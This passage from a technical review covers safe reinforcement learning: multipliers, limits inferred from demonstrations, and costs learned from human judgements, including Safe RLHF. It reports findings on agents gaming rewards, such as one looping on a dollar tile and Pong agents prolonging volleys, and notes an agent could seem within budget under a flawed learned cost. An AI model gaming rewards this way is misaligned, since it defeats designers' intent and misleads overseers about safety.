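Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the Lagrangian itself. The standard L is linear in λ, so the multiplier that minimises it for a given policy is always either zero or the largest value allowed. Their alternative avoids these all-or-nothing values, and it met the average budget in all six test settings.

It is also possible to break the tie between policies by paying the agent a small bonus for acting randomly. With a suitable bonus, the robot's best policy crosses with probability

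1 / (1 + e^((λ − 2)/0.1)).

This is 27% at λ = 2.1, 10% at λ = 2.22 and 5% at λ = 2.3. A single multiplier now produces the policy the designers want. With the step size still at 1, the update from the table settles at 2.22 instead of cycling.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a bonus of this kind and also pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero. In a test with two options, where the best policy is a 30/70 mixture, this method converged while a standard multiplier method kept oscillating.

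Lu and colleagues also prove that their final policy comes close to meeting the limits. Proofs for standard multiplier methods usually cover only a mixture, made by storing every policy from training and picking one at random. For the warehouse robot, this random choice has roughly a one-in-ten chance of installing a policy that always crosses. The new proofs apply to environments small enough to list in a table and, for larger environments, to one simple family of policies. They do not cover the deep networks that most applications use.

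Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead chooses each update so that the new policy should stay within the budget. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls it the first general-purpose algorithm with such a guarantee. In practice, the guarantee depends on approximations.

### Setting several limits at once

The case for limits is strongest when there are several kinds of behaviour to control. Roy and colleagues, who worked on computer-controlled characters at the video-game company Ubisoft, required their agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time.

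The first experiments used fixed penalties. Each requirement had seven possible weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and one agent was trained for every combination of weights.

| Requirements | Training runs | Agents that met them and navigated well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interfered with navigation, so all seven weights satisfied that requirement. Avoiding the lava interfered much more, and most of the 49 agents either broke a requirement or navigated poorly. The search over 343 combinations might have found a good agent if it had used a finer grid or more than one run per combination. But designers usually have more than three requirements, and each extra one multiplies the number of runs by seven.

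Roy and colleagues then replaced the weights with limits and multipliers, and made three changes to the usual method. One was to define each cost as a yes-or-no event, so each limit is how often the event may happen. With other kinds of cost, designers may first have to train an agent without limits to find out what a typical cost is. Yes-or-no costs also make it easy to require a behaviour as well as forbid one, because "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time". Rewarding the agent for looking could have given it a reason to delay reaching the goal, since reaching it ends the run.

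They also normalised the multipliers, so that the weights on the limits and the main reward always add up to 1. To test this, they gave an agent an impossible limit, never touching the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the weight on the impossible limit kept growing until training broke down, while training with normalised multipliers stayed stable.

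Normalising the weights creates another problem, because violated limits take most of the weight and leave little for the main reward. When Roy and colleagues imposed five limits at once, adding a speed limit and a cap on jumping, the agent learned to obey all five but never learned to reach the goal, so like the parked robot it complied without doing its task.

The third change added a requirement that the agent reach the goal in 99% of runs. Training put more weight on success for as long as the agent fell short. With this requirement, the agent met all five limits and reached the goal. It learned even faster when the weight on the success requirement also applied to the main reward, which gives the agent credit for getting closer to the goal. In a much larger game world with buildings and uneven ground, an agent trained this way met four limits and an 80% success requirement after up to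 50 million training steps.

The comparison with fixed penalties is not quite even, because each agent with fixed penalties trained for 3 million steps and each agent with five limits trained for 10 million. But the 343 failed fixed-penalty runs together used about 100 times as much training as one run with five limits.

### How reliably agents stay within their budgets

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of multipliers against fixed weights. The researchers trained 2,480 agents on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019). In these tasks, simulated robots have to move around hazards or run without breaking a speed limit. The researchers set two budgets for each task and trained ten agents per method at each budget.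 They chose the fixed weight separately for every budget, after trying 25 values.

| Method | Average cost within budget (out of 16 cases) | Largest overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, tuned for each budget | 9 | 27% |
| Ordinary multiplier update | 12 | 11% |
| PID update | 9 | 175% |

The ordinary multiplier was the most reliable, and in its four failures it exceeded the budget only slightly. The fixed weights often kept the average cost well below the budget. On one task, it was 4.75 against a budget of 25. The PID result may understate how well the method can work, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, which did not use the rate of change.

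Agents varied widely around these averages. On a running task with a cost limit of 400, the ten agents trained with the ordinary multiplier had an average cost of 315, but the standard deviation was 191, so some probably went well over the limit. Spoor and colleagues suggest that designers might train with a stricter limit than they need.

The choice of budget can matter as much as the choice of weight did. With the ordinary multiplier, lowering the budget from 25 to 10 cut the average return from 22.8 to 6.6 on a task where the robot travels to a series of goals, but made almost no difference on a task where it moves in a circle. A designer who doesn't know this trade-off may set a budget that sacrifices most of the agent's performance for a small gain in safety.

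Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, tested more methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten agents for each combination and a budget of 25. Agents trained with the ordinary multiplier stayed within the budget on average in 23 of the 24 environments, compared with 19 for the PID version and 12 when the researchers subtracted the cost from the reward. They did not tune that penalty to each budget, so a carefully tuned one could probably do better than 12.

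The ordinary multiplier was reliable but earned low rewards. Among the methods that stayed within budget, it had the highest reward in only two environments. A method that raises its penalty weight step by step while the limit is violated did so in eight, though it met the budget in only 17.

Methods that use multipliers still need other tuning. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced how far the policy could change in one update, three of the methods earned a reward of about 81 on a block-pushing task, up from between 25 and 34.

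Even when most runs go well, a few can go very badly. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports 1,200 test runs in which agents trained with the ordinary multiplier drove a simulated car. The cost stayed within the budget in 79% of the runs but was more than four times the budget in 13%.

### What designers still have to supply

With a constraint, designers don't have to choose a weight, but they still have to supply a cost, written or learned. Li and colleagues tested a written cost and one learned from comparisons on six simulated tasks, using multipliers and a budget of 20 for both. Measured by the written cost, agents trained on it finished with average costs between 18.5 and 20.8, while those trained on the learned cost finished between 17.8 and 20.7. The multiplier therefore worked about equally well with either source.

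That depends on the quality of the learned cost. Two other methods in the same comparison produced agents with costs of 3.4 to 17.3 and 20.4 to 28.2. A multiplier can control only the cost it receives, so if the learned cost rates dangerous behaviour too low, the agent can appear to meet its budget while its true cost exceeds it.

A limit on the average also doesn't restrict when the agent uses its allowance. Suppose one delivery in ten takes place during the shift change, when the walkway is crowded. The long route is congested then too, and earns 6 instead of 8. Crossing therefore earns the robot 4 more than the long route during the shift change and 2 more at any other time, so the best policy within the 10% limit is to cross on every delivery during the shift change and never when the walkway is quiet.

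*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier is unsuited to limits that must hold in every situation, because it applies one weight to violations pooled from all of them. It proposes a network that calculates a separate multiplier for each situation. In the warehouse, this would help only if the cost distinguished a crowded walkway from an empty one, which the map-based rule does not.

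## How can limits be inferred from demonstrations?

Designers who cannot write down a penalty may still know people who behave acceptably. Inverse constraint learning takes trajectories from such people, or from programs that already obey a limit, and infers what the limit forbids. It assumes that if a competent demonstrator passes up an option with a higher reward, that option was probably forbidden.

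Suppose experienced staff steer the warehouse robot by remote control. They know to stay off the walkway, but nobody has written this down. The designers record five deliveries, all by the long route, although the shortcut earns 10 and the long route only 8. To turn this into a probability, they assume that the chance of each choice is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so staff usually choose the better-paid option but not always. If both routes were allowed, staff would take the long one with probability

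e⁸ / (e⁸ + e¹⁰) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12.

The probability of five long-route deliveries in a row would then be 0.12⁵, or about 0.00002. If the shortcut is forbidden, the long route is the only way to deliver and the probability is 1. The recordings are therefore about 40,000 times as likely with a prohibition as without one. A designer who had put the chance of a prohibition at 1 in 1,000 should now put it at about 98%.

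This depends on how strongly reward influences the staff. If the difference between the routes mattered only a tenth as much to them, they would choose the long one 45% of the time, and the chance of five in a row would be about 2%. It also depends on knowing the reward. If staff know that the shortcut jolts the parcels and is really worth only 6, the chance of five long-route deliveries is 53% even without a prohibition. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume the reward is known and look for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the data.

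### Searching for the most likely prohibition

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) uses this idea without probabilities. Its algorithm generates trajectories that would have earned a higher reward than the demonstrations, labels them unsafe, and searches for a forbidden region that every unsafe trajectory enters and no demonstration does. More than one region may meet this condition.

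Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the candidates by how likely they make the demonstrations. For a set of prohibitions C, the probability of a demonstrated trajectory is

e^(its return) / Z(C),

where Z(C) is the sum of e^(return) over every trajectory that C allows. If the demonstration breaks C, its probability is 0. Each new prohibition removes trajectories from Z(C), which makes the remaining ones more likely. The best prohibition is therefore the one that rules out the most behaviour the designers would otherwise have expected, without ruling out anything the demonstrators did.

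The warehouse robot can also stay parked for a reward of 0. With no prohibitions, the formula predicts the shortcut 88% of the time, the long route 12% and parking 0.004%. Forbidding the shortcut removes far more of the expected behaviour than forbidding parking, so the search adds that prohibition first. It chooses prohibitions one at a time, taking the best remaining one at each step, because trying every combination would take too long.

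Forbidding parking would also make the demonstrations very slightly more likely, so a search that only maximised likelihood would forbid everything the staff never did. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of the objective that also penalises larger sets of prohibitions. In the example, forbidding the shortcut raises the logarithm of the likelihood by 10.6, and then forbidding parking raises it by another 0.002. Any penalty per prohibition between those two values forbids only the shortcut, as intended.

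Scobee and Sastry also show how to avoid guessing the reward. They recorded people walking through an empty space and learned a reward from those recordings. They then used recordings made after an obstacle was added to look for it. The reward already accounts for how people prefer to walk, so a change in their paths is evidence of the obstacle.

The method needs demonstrators who never break a rule. If one member of staff crosses the walkway once, the recordings have zero probability under the prohibition, no matter how many other deliveries respected it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the search may then return a less restrictive set of constraints.

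### Learning the limit with a neural network

A search over individual states is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and joint angles. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of prohibitions with a neural network that rates each combination of state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps:

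1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping to what the network allows, using a multiplier.
2. Adjust the network to raise its ratings of the demonstrated behaviour and lower its ratings of the policy's behaviour.

If the policy still uses a shortcut that the demonstrators avoid, the second step lowers the shortcut's rating. Once the policy behaves like the demonstrators, the two adjustments cancel out. An extra term pulls all ratings towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

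In one experiment on reward hacking, the designers wanted an agent to drive clockwise around a rectangular track, and it earned a reward of 3 each time it drove onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. With no limit, the agent stepped back and forth on one tile and earned more than the demonstrator. With the learned limit, it performed as well as the demonstrator, although nobody had described the trick to the algorithm.

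The researchers also used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden limit was a line 3 units behind the origin. Agents trained with the learned limit again matched the demonstrators. So did agents trained with a variant of imitation learning, which is related to the motion discriminators that score how closely a character's movement resembles recordings. A simpler classifier, trained to separate demonstrations from unrestricted behaviour, did much worse.

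The imitation variant failed when Anwar and colleagues reused the Ant's limits for two other agents, a simple robot that earned reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units and an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the limit from the full method let them perform as well as the demonstrators. The other two limits forbade too much. Agents trained with them never crossed the line, but they earned less than agents trained with no limit, whose runs ended as soon as they crossed it.

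### Learning from several tasks

The full method can make the same mistake. Suppose the staff demonstrate only deliveries to the packing bench, so they never enter the loading bay. Policies usually act with some randomness during training, so the robot sometimes enters the bay. Forbidding the bay then helps to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the staff's, so the algorithm forbids it. This error matters only when the robot is given a task in the bay, such as unloading a lorry.

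Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use demonstrations of several tasks that share the same limits. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They treat the learning process as a game between two players. The policy player trains one policy per task to earn as much as possible under the current cost. The constraint player then chooses the cost c with the largest total, over all tasks, of

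J_c(policy) − J_c(demonstrators),

where J_c is the average total cost, as before. The first term covers the policies from every round so far.

In the first round nothing is forbidden, so the warehouse robot takes the shortcut and the constraint player puts a cost on the walkway. In the next round, the robot might cut through the break room for a reward of 9, which the staff also never do, and the new cost covers both places. The rounds continue until the robot can no longer find higher-reward behaviour that the staff avoided. A cost on the loading bay would now count against the staff who demonstrated unloading, so the constraint player gains nothing by adding one.

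Kim and colleagues proved that, in the single-task version, after enough rounds at least one of the costs produces a policy that earns as much reward as the demonstrators and has a true cost at most slightly above theirs. The proof assumes that the true cost is among the candidates and that the algorithm can solve each step. The algorithm does not have to find the true cost, because several costs can lead to the same good behaviour on the demonstrated task.

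A new task may need the true cost, which is much harder to find. Kim and colleagues show that demonstrations can identify it if there are as many independent demonstrated policies as combinations of state and action, and if each policy could have earned more by breaking the limit. A grid of 100 cells with four possible moves in each would require 400 such policies.

### Why the learned limit depends on the machine

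Even with ideal demonstrations, the learned limit may differ from the one the demonstrators had in mind. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show that inverse constraint learning finds the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set alone. The failure set contains the states in which the agent has already failed, such as when a car is touching a tree. The tube also includes every state from which failure is unavoidable, such as when the car is too close to the tree and moving too fast to avoid it.

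Suppose the staff make their recordings with a heavy robot that slows down by 1 m/s every second. At 2 m/s, it needs 2 m to stop. If it is heading straight for the walkway at that speed from 1 m away, it has not yet entered the walkway but is certain to do so. The staff never let the robot get into this position, so the learned limit forbids driving towards the walkway at 2 m/s from less than 2 m away.

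The first part of the proof shows that demonstrations cannot distinguish the two sets. A policy that never fails also never enters a state from which it must fail, so forbidding those states as well leaves the best safe policy unchanged. The second part shows which set the algorithm learns. With no limit and some randomness, the policy visits every state at least occasionally. The best classifier for telling it apart from the demonstrators scores each state by

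log(policy's visits / demonstrators' visits),

which is infinite wherever the demonstrators never go. If they visit every state from which they can stay safe, the remaining states are exactly the tube. Real demonstrators leave many safe states unvisited, and the learned limit may forbid some of those too.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with a circular obstacle and two versions of a simulated car. One version could adjust its speed and turning rate about twice as much as the other. They trained the multi-task method on about 200 demonstrations per car and calculated the true tubes separately. The less agile car had the larger tube, and each learned limit roughly matched the tube of the car that supplied the data. For a very agile machine, the tube and the failure set are nearly the same, so earlier experiments with agile robots could miss the difference.

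The difference matters when designers reuse a limit. A light robot that slows down by 4 m/s every second needs only 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. Under the heavy robot's limit, it must start slowing 2 m from the walkway, so it loses time without becoming safer.

If the light robot's limit is applied to the heavy robot, it allows 2 m/s at a distance of 1 m, where the heavy robot can no longer stop. Training can still produce a safe heavy robot, because the robot can stay out of the forbidden states only by braking earlier. But a filter that intervenes only when the next state is forbidden would act at 0.5 m, which is too late.

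Qadri and colleagues argue that the light robot's limit would also make the heavy robot overcautious, unless the light one could stop instantly, but this appears to be mistaken. If the light robot can do everything the heavy one can, then any state where failure is unavoidable for the light robot is also one where it is unavoidable for the heavy robot, so the heavy robot has to avoid those states anyway.

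Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned limit forbids, but they have not tested this. They also suggest learning limits from features that do not depend on the machine. Anwar and colleagues did something similar when they transferred the Ant's limit to the simple robot, since they had trained the limit's network on position alone.

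Scobee and Sastry's search can separate the two sets because it uses a model of the environment. Once it forbids a location, it also rules out any action that is certain to lead there. If that leaves an earlier location with no permitted action, it rules out the actions leading to that location too. Forbidding only the walkway can therefore explain why the staff brake early.

The tube is the more useful set for some purposes, such as filtering, because a filter has to act before failure becomes unavoidable. Engineers also learn barrier functions from demonstrations for this purpose.

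### Forbidden, unrewarding or merely unvisited

Demonstrators may avoid a place because it is forbidden, because they gain little by going there, or because no task took them near it. When the reward is known, the likelihood calculation can usually account for low reward. Few demonstrators would visit an unrewarding place even if it were allowed, so its absence from the recordings is weak evidence that it is forbidden. When the reward is unknown, it is much harder to tell whether a place is forbidden or just unrewarding.

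*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) estimates preferences and limits together from demonstrators who want different things. In the simulated grid, some demonstrators prefer to walk on grass and others on rock, but nobody may enter water. The algorithm receives 20 unlabelled trajectories, sorts them into two groups and estimates what each group likes. It then forbids unvisited cells if doing so makes all the trajectories sufficiently more likely. It cannot forbid a cell that one group avoids but the other uses.

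The algorithm correctly flagged the water as forbidden, but it also flagged some ordinary cells that neither group had visited. Over 50 repetitions, on average 87% of the flagged cells were really forbidden, and the algorithm wrongly flagged about 2% of the allowed ones. When Shah and colleagues told it to assume a single set of preferences, the figures were 86% and 2%. Modelling two sets of preferences made little difference to the inferred limits, presumably because the pooled trajectories already showed that both grass and rock were allowed.

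### Learning from safe demonstrations alone

Most neural methods learn a limit by comparing the demonstrations with behaviour that breaks it. The policy may produce this behaviour by breaking the limit during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse full of people. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a way to generate this behaviour in a learned model instead.

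The algorithm first trains a model on the demonstrations to predict how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly and uses the model to predict what would have happened. If the altered version would earn more reward, including what the robot could earn afterwards, the algorithm treats it as forbidden. Without sending a robot onto the walkway, the warehouse designers could learn that turning onto it would have saved time.

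Zhang and colleagues prove that such an alternative must break the limit at some step if the demonstrator does as well as the limit allows and the predictions are correct. Otherwise, the demonstrator could have switched to it and earned more. The proof does not identify which step breaks the limit, so the algorithm raises the average cost of the whole stretch. A demonstrator who is merely slow can also make a harmless faster route look forbidden.

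The algorithm also uses the demonstrations directly. If a small change to the demonstrator's path would earn more reward, the limit probably prevents that change, so the boundary should be nearby. When designers already know the form of the limit, this can be enough to locate the boundary. A related method used a single demonstration to place HalfCheetah's boundary at −2.98, when the true value was −3. It was less accurate for a version of the Ant, where it placed the same boundary at −2.05.

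To test their method on limits of unknown shape, Zhang and colleagues compared it with ICSDICE, an older method that also received trajectories that might break the limit. They used each learned limit to plan routes through four simulated mazes and measured the share of time the agent spent in forbidden areas.

| Maze | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues | Planner with the true map |
|---|---|---|---|
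| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

Even with the true map, the agent sometimes cut corners. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. On one task, violations fell from 88 to 3 steps per 1,000. The method still needs a known reward and a model that stays accurate slightly away from the demonstrations.

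Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, do not try to recover the limit. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, learns how much reward to expect from each action, and a classifier estimates how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, the agent receives a penalty instead of the task reward. SafeQIL also keeps the expected reward in those states low, using a demonstrated state as the benchmark. The agent can still enter such states, but it does better by returning to familiar ones.

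They collected 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks from people steering simulated robots with a keyboard.

| Task | Cost with no limit | Cost with SafeQIL | Reward with SafeQIL | Demonstrators' reward (cost 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 49 | 34 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392 | 29 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 70 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245 | 57 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

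SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30–92% but never to zero, although the demonstrators incurred no cost on any task. On the button task, the cost also varied widely between training runs, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 73. The agents earned negative rewards on the last two tasks, so some of their caution reduced their performance.

Older methods did not do consistently better. On the goal task, Anwar and colleagues' method had a cost of 63 under one group of settings, compared with 49 for the agent with no limit. This comparison is slightly unfair because the two agents used different underlying algorithms. With the same algorithm and settings but no limit, the cost was 61, so the learned limit made almost no difference. A method that estimates a range of possible constraints did much better than SafeQIL on the circling task, with a cost of 5, but its reward on the button task fell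 to −14.

### Limits that depend on what came before

A robot may have to wait for a green light before it crosses, so whether its position is acceptable depends on what has already happened. A cost calculated from one moment at a time cannot express this unless the state includes a record of the relevant events. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns these limits as formulas in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

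Another method also alternates between learning a policy and learning a limit, but it finds the limit with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with simple formulas, combines and alters them, and keeps those that reject the most trajectories from earlier policies. A formula that rejects any demonstration scores zero. The algorithm also favours short formulas.

In one navigation task, the agent had to stay more than 0.2 units from red areas at all times, and more than 0.25 units from blue areas until it came within 0.08 units of a green one. From 20 demonstrations, an algorithm learned a formula with thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081 for these distances. Designers can read and check such a formula much as they would a written rule.

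To test the formulas, Cho and colleagues generated trajectories that fully satisfied an example formula for each task and checked the trajectories against the true limit.

| Task | True limit | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
| Wiping a surface | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% |
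| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper at the right stages | 11.2% |

The average was 7.8%, but these figures exclude any mistakes the policy makes in following the formula. In new environments, where policies had to follow the learned formulas, 63.3% of the peg-insertion runs broke the true limit. The demonstrations used holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, and the tests used tilts of 45 and 90 degrees. Cho and colleagues attribute the high rate partly to the multiplier, which lets the policy trade some violations for reward, and partly to counting a whole run as a violation if it broke the limit at a single step. The five other methods they tested broke the limits in more than 85.9% of runs on every task, except one method on the wiping task, where the robot often got stuck at the start.

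## How can a behaviour score be learned from human judgements?

Inverse constraint learning needs people who can do the task well. Many people who could not steer a robot with a dozen joints can still tell from a video whether it moved badly. Their judgements can be enough to train a behaviour score.

### Learning from comparisons

Suppose warehouse staff watch pairs of short clips and say which of the two is worse. The usual way to turn their answers into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of someone choosing clip A as the worse one is

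e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference)),

where the difference is A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, people split evenly. A difference of 1 means that 73% choose A, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 4 means 98%.

If 88% of staff say that crossing in front of a pedestrian is worse than crossing an empty walkway, it must score 2 points higher. If 73% say that crossing an empty walkway is worse than taking the long route, the empty crossing must score 1 point higher than the long route. Crossing in front of a pedestrian then scores 3 points higher than the long route, so the model predicts that 95% would rate it worse, although nobody has compared the two. Real clips are all different, so a neural network calculates each score from the clip itself. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded answers as well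 as possible.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this practical for agents controlled by neural networks. They used the learned score as the agent's entire reward. While the agent trained on the current score, people compared pairs of its clips and chose the better one, and a network updated the score to fit their answers. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer.

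Agents trained with 700 comparisons per task came close to those trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons, about five hours of work. Agents matched or beat ordinary training on some of these games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward.

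Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people's comparisons were more consistent than their numerical ratings. On the robot tasks, a score fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to the true total reward of each clip, probably because those totals varied so much in size. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the score captured only part of the true reward, because of distribution shift. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they kept up extremely long volleys. Fresh comparisons let people mark such behaviour down once it appears.

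### The missing zero

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score, or subtracting 5, changes no difference and therefore no predicted answer:

| Behaviour | Score | Score + 5 | Score − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | −2 | 3 | −7 |
| Crossing an empty walkway | −1 | 4 | −6 |
| Crossing in front of a pedestrian | 1 | 6 | −4 |

Adding the same fixed penalty to every delivery does not change which policy is best. Christiano and colleagues could therefore shift their scores to average zero without changing what people's answers implied.

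Adding a constant to every score can change which policies meet a limit. Suppose the designers require an average score of at most 0. With the original scores, this limit allows the robot to cross an empty walkway but rules out always crossing in front of pedestrians. With 5 added, no policy meets the limit, so a multiplier would keep rising. With 5 subtracted, every policy meets it, so the multiplier would fall to zero and the robot could cross at any time. All three columns fit the staff's comparisons equally well, so a limit of 0 has no definite meaning until something else fixes the scale's zero point.

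Labels can do this if staff also mark each clip as acceptable or unacceptable, and the designers fit the scores so that a clip with score s has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) of being marked unacceptable. A score of 0 then means that staff are evenly divided. The scores in the original column imply that 27% of staff will object to crossing an empty walkway, while those in the column with 5 added imply that 98% will. If about a quarter of staff object, only the original column fits.

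The designers could also use a reference case, by picking a clip that staff consider only just acceptable, giving it a score of 0 and comparing other clips with it. The two approaches are closely related. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) writes safety labels for language-model answers as comparisons with a reference answer, and defines an answer as safe if its cost is at most 0.

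### Scoring helpfulness and harm separately

Training a language model on human judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Typically, people compare two answers to the same prompt. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, argue that a single comparison forces people to weigh helpfulness against harm. Their example is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so anyone choosing the better answer overall must decide how much each quality counts.

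Dai and colleagues therefore asked annotators about helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset that also separates the two, reports that helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with safety labels, so a single score would have to combine two nearly unrelated quantities using weights that nobody had chosen.

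The helpfulness comparisons train a reward, and the harm judgements train a cost. Annotators say which of two answers is more harmful and label each answer safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, or unsafe otherwise. Training fits the cost to both kinds of judgement, so unsafe answers should score above 0 and safe ones below. Dai and colleagues describe the safety labels as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

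Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee, so they limited the average instead:

average cost + d ≤ 0.

The designers choose d, and a larger value requires a lower average cost. During training, a multiplier balances the cost against the reward. The average cost is not the rate of harmful answers, because the costs are not yes-or-no values like those Roy and colleagues used for video-game characters. For example, if 70% of answers have a cost of −3 and the harmful 30% have a cost of 5, the average is −0.6, which meets the limit when d = 0.

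The share of harmful answers on a test set fell from 53% to 2.5% over three rounds of training, according to human annotators, who also rated the final model as more helpful. The constraint was not the only cause of these improvements. Each round used new judgements, and from the second round onwards the researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data.

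Other experiments better isolate the effect of each component. Dai and colleagues kept the learned reward and cost but replaced the multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the middle weights did worse than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. When they replaced the cost with an ordinary safe/unsafe classifier's output, harmlessness improved much less. The safe/unsafe labels set the cost's zero point, but comparisons seem to add useful information about how harmful an answer is.

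Later work has mostly changed how the limit is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and it adds a high-confidence statistical test. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates answers. The same paper mentions SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on the judgements.

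### Which step made the trajectory unsafe?

Safe RLHF can treat each answer as a single action, but a delivery consists of hundreds of actions. If staff mark the whole delivery as unacceptable, the label does not show which action was at fault. This is called the credit assignment problem.

Suppose the robot turned right at shelf 12 and then crossed the walkway in every unacceptable delivery, and did neither in the acceptable ones. If a delivery's score is the sum of its steps' scores, the labels fit equally well with 6 for the turn and 0 for the crossing, 0 for the turn and 6 for the crossing, or 3 for each. Adding an acceptable delivery in which the robot turned right but stayed off the walkway would make 0 for the turn and 6 for the crossing the best fit of the three.

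Shorter clips contain fewer moments that could explain a judgement, but staff may not be able to tell from a one-second clip whether the robot stopped in time. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips improved the score more per comparison but less per frame of video.

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, train a policy from labels on whole trajectories. Their method, TraC, is offline, which means that it learns from stored recordings and takes no new actions during training. It has three steps:

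1. Train a reference policy to imitate all the recordings.
2. Sort the recordings. Safe trajectories with high returns are desirable, while unsafe trajectories and some safe ones with low returns are undesirable.
3. Train a new policy, starting from the reference, so that its own probabilities classify the two groups correctly.

The policy itself supplies the score. Leaving aside a discount for later steps, a trajectory's score is

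α × the sum over its steps of log(new policy's probability of the action / reference policy's probability),

where α sets the scale. If the new policy makes each of ten actions 10% more likely than the reference does, the score is 0.95 with α = 1, and the classifier gives the trajectory a 72% chance of being desirable.

An undesirable label makes every action in the trajectory less likely, including the harmless ones. Harmless actions also appear in desirable trajectories, which make them more likely again. The method therefore relies on varied trajectories to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. A policy trained only on undesirable trajectories earned very low rewards and sometimes had very high costs.

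Gong and colleagues compared TraC with seven other methods on 38 simulated tasks. Each cell below gives the average reward and then the average cost, scaled so that the limit is 1.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium | BulletGym (short robot tasks) | MetaDrive (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all recordings | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| Imitate safe recordings only | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
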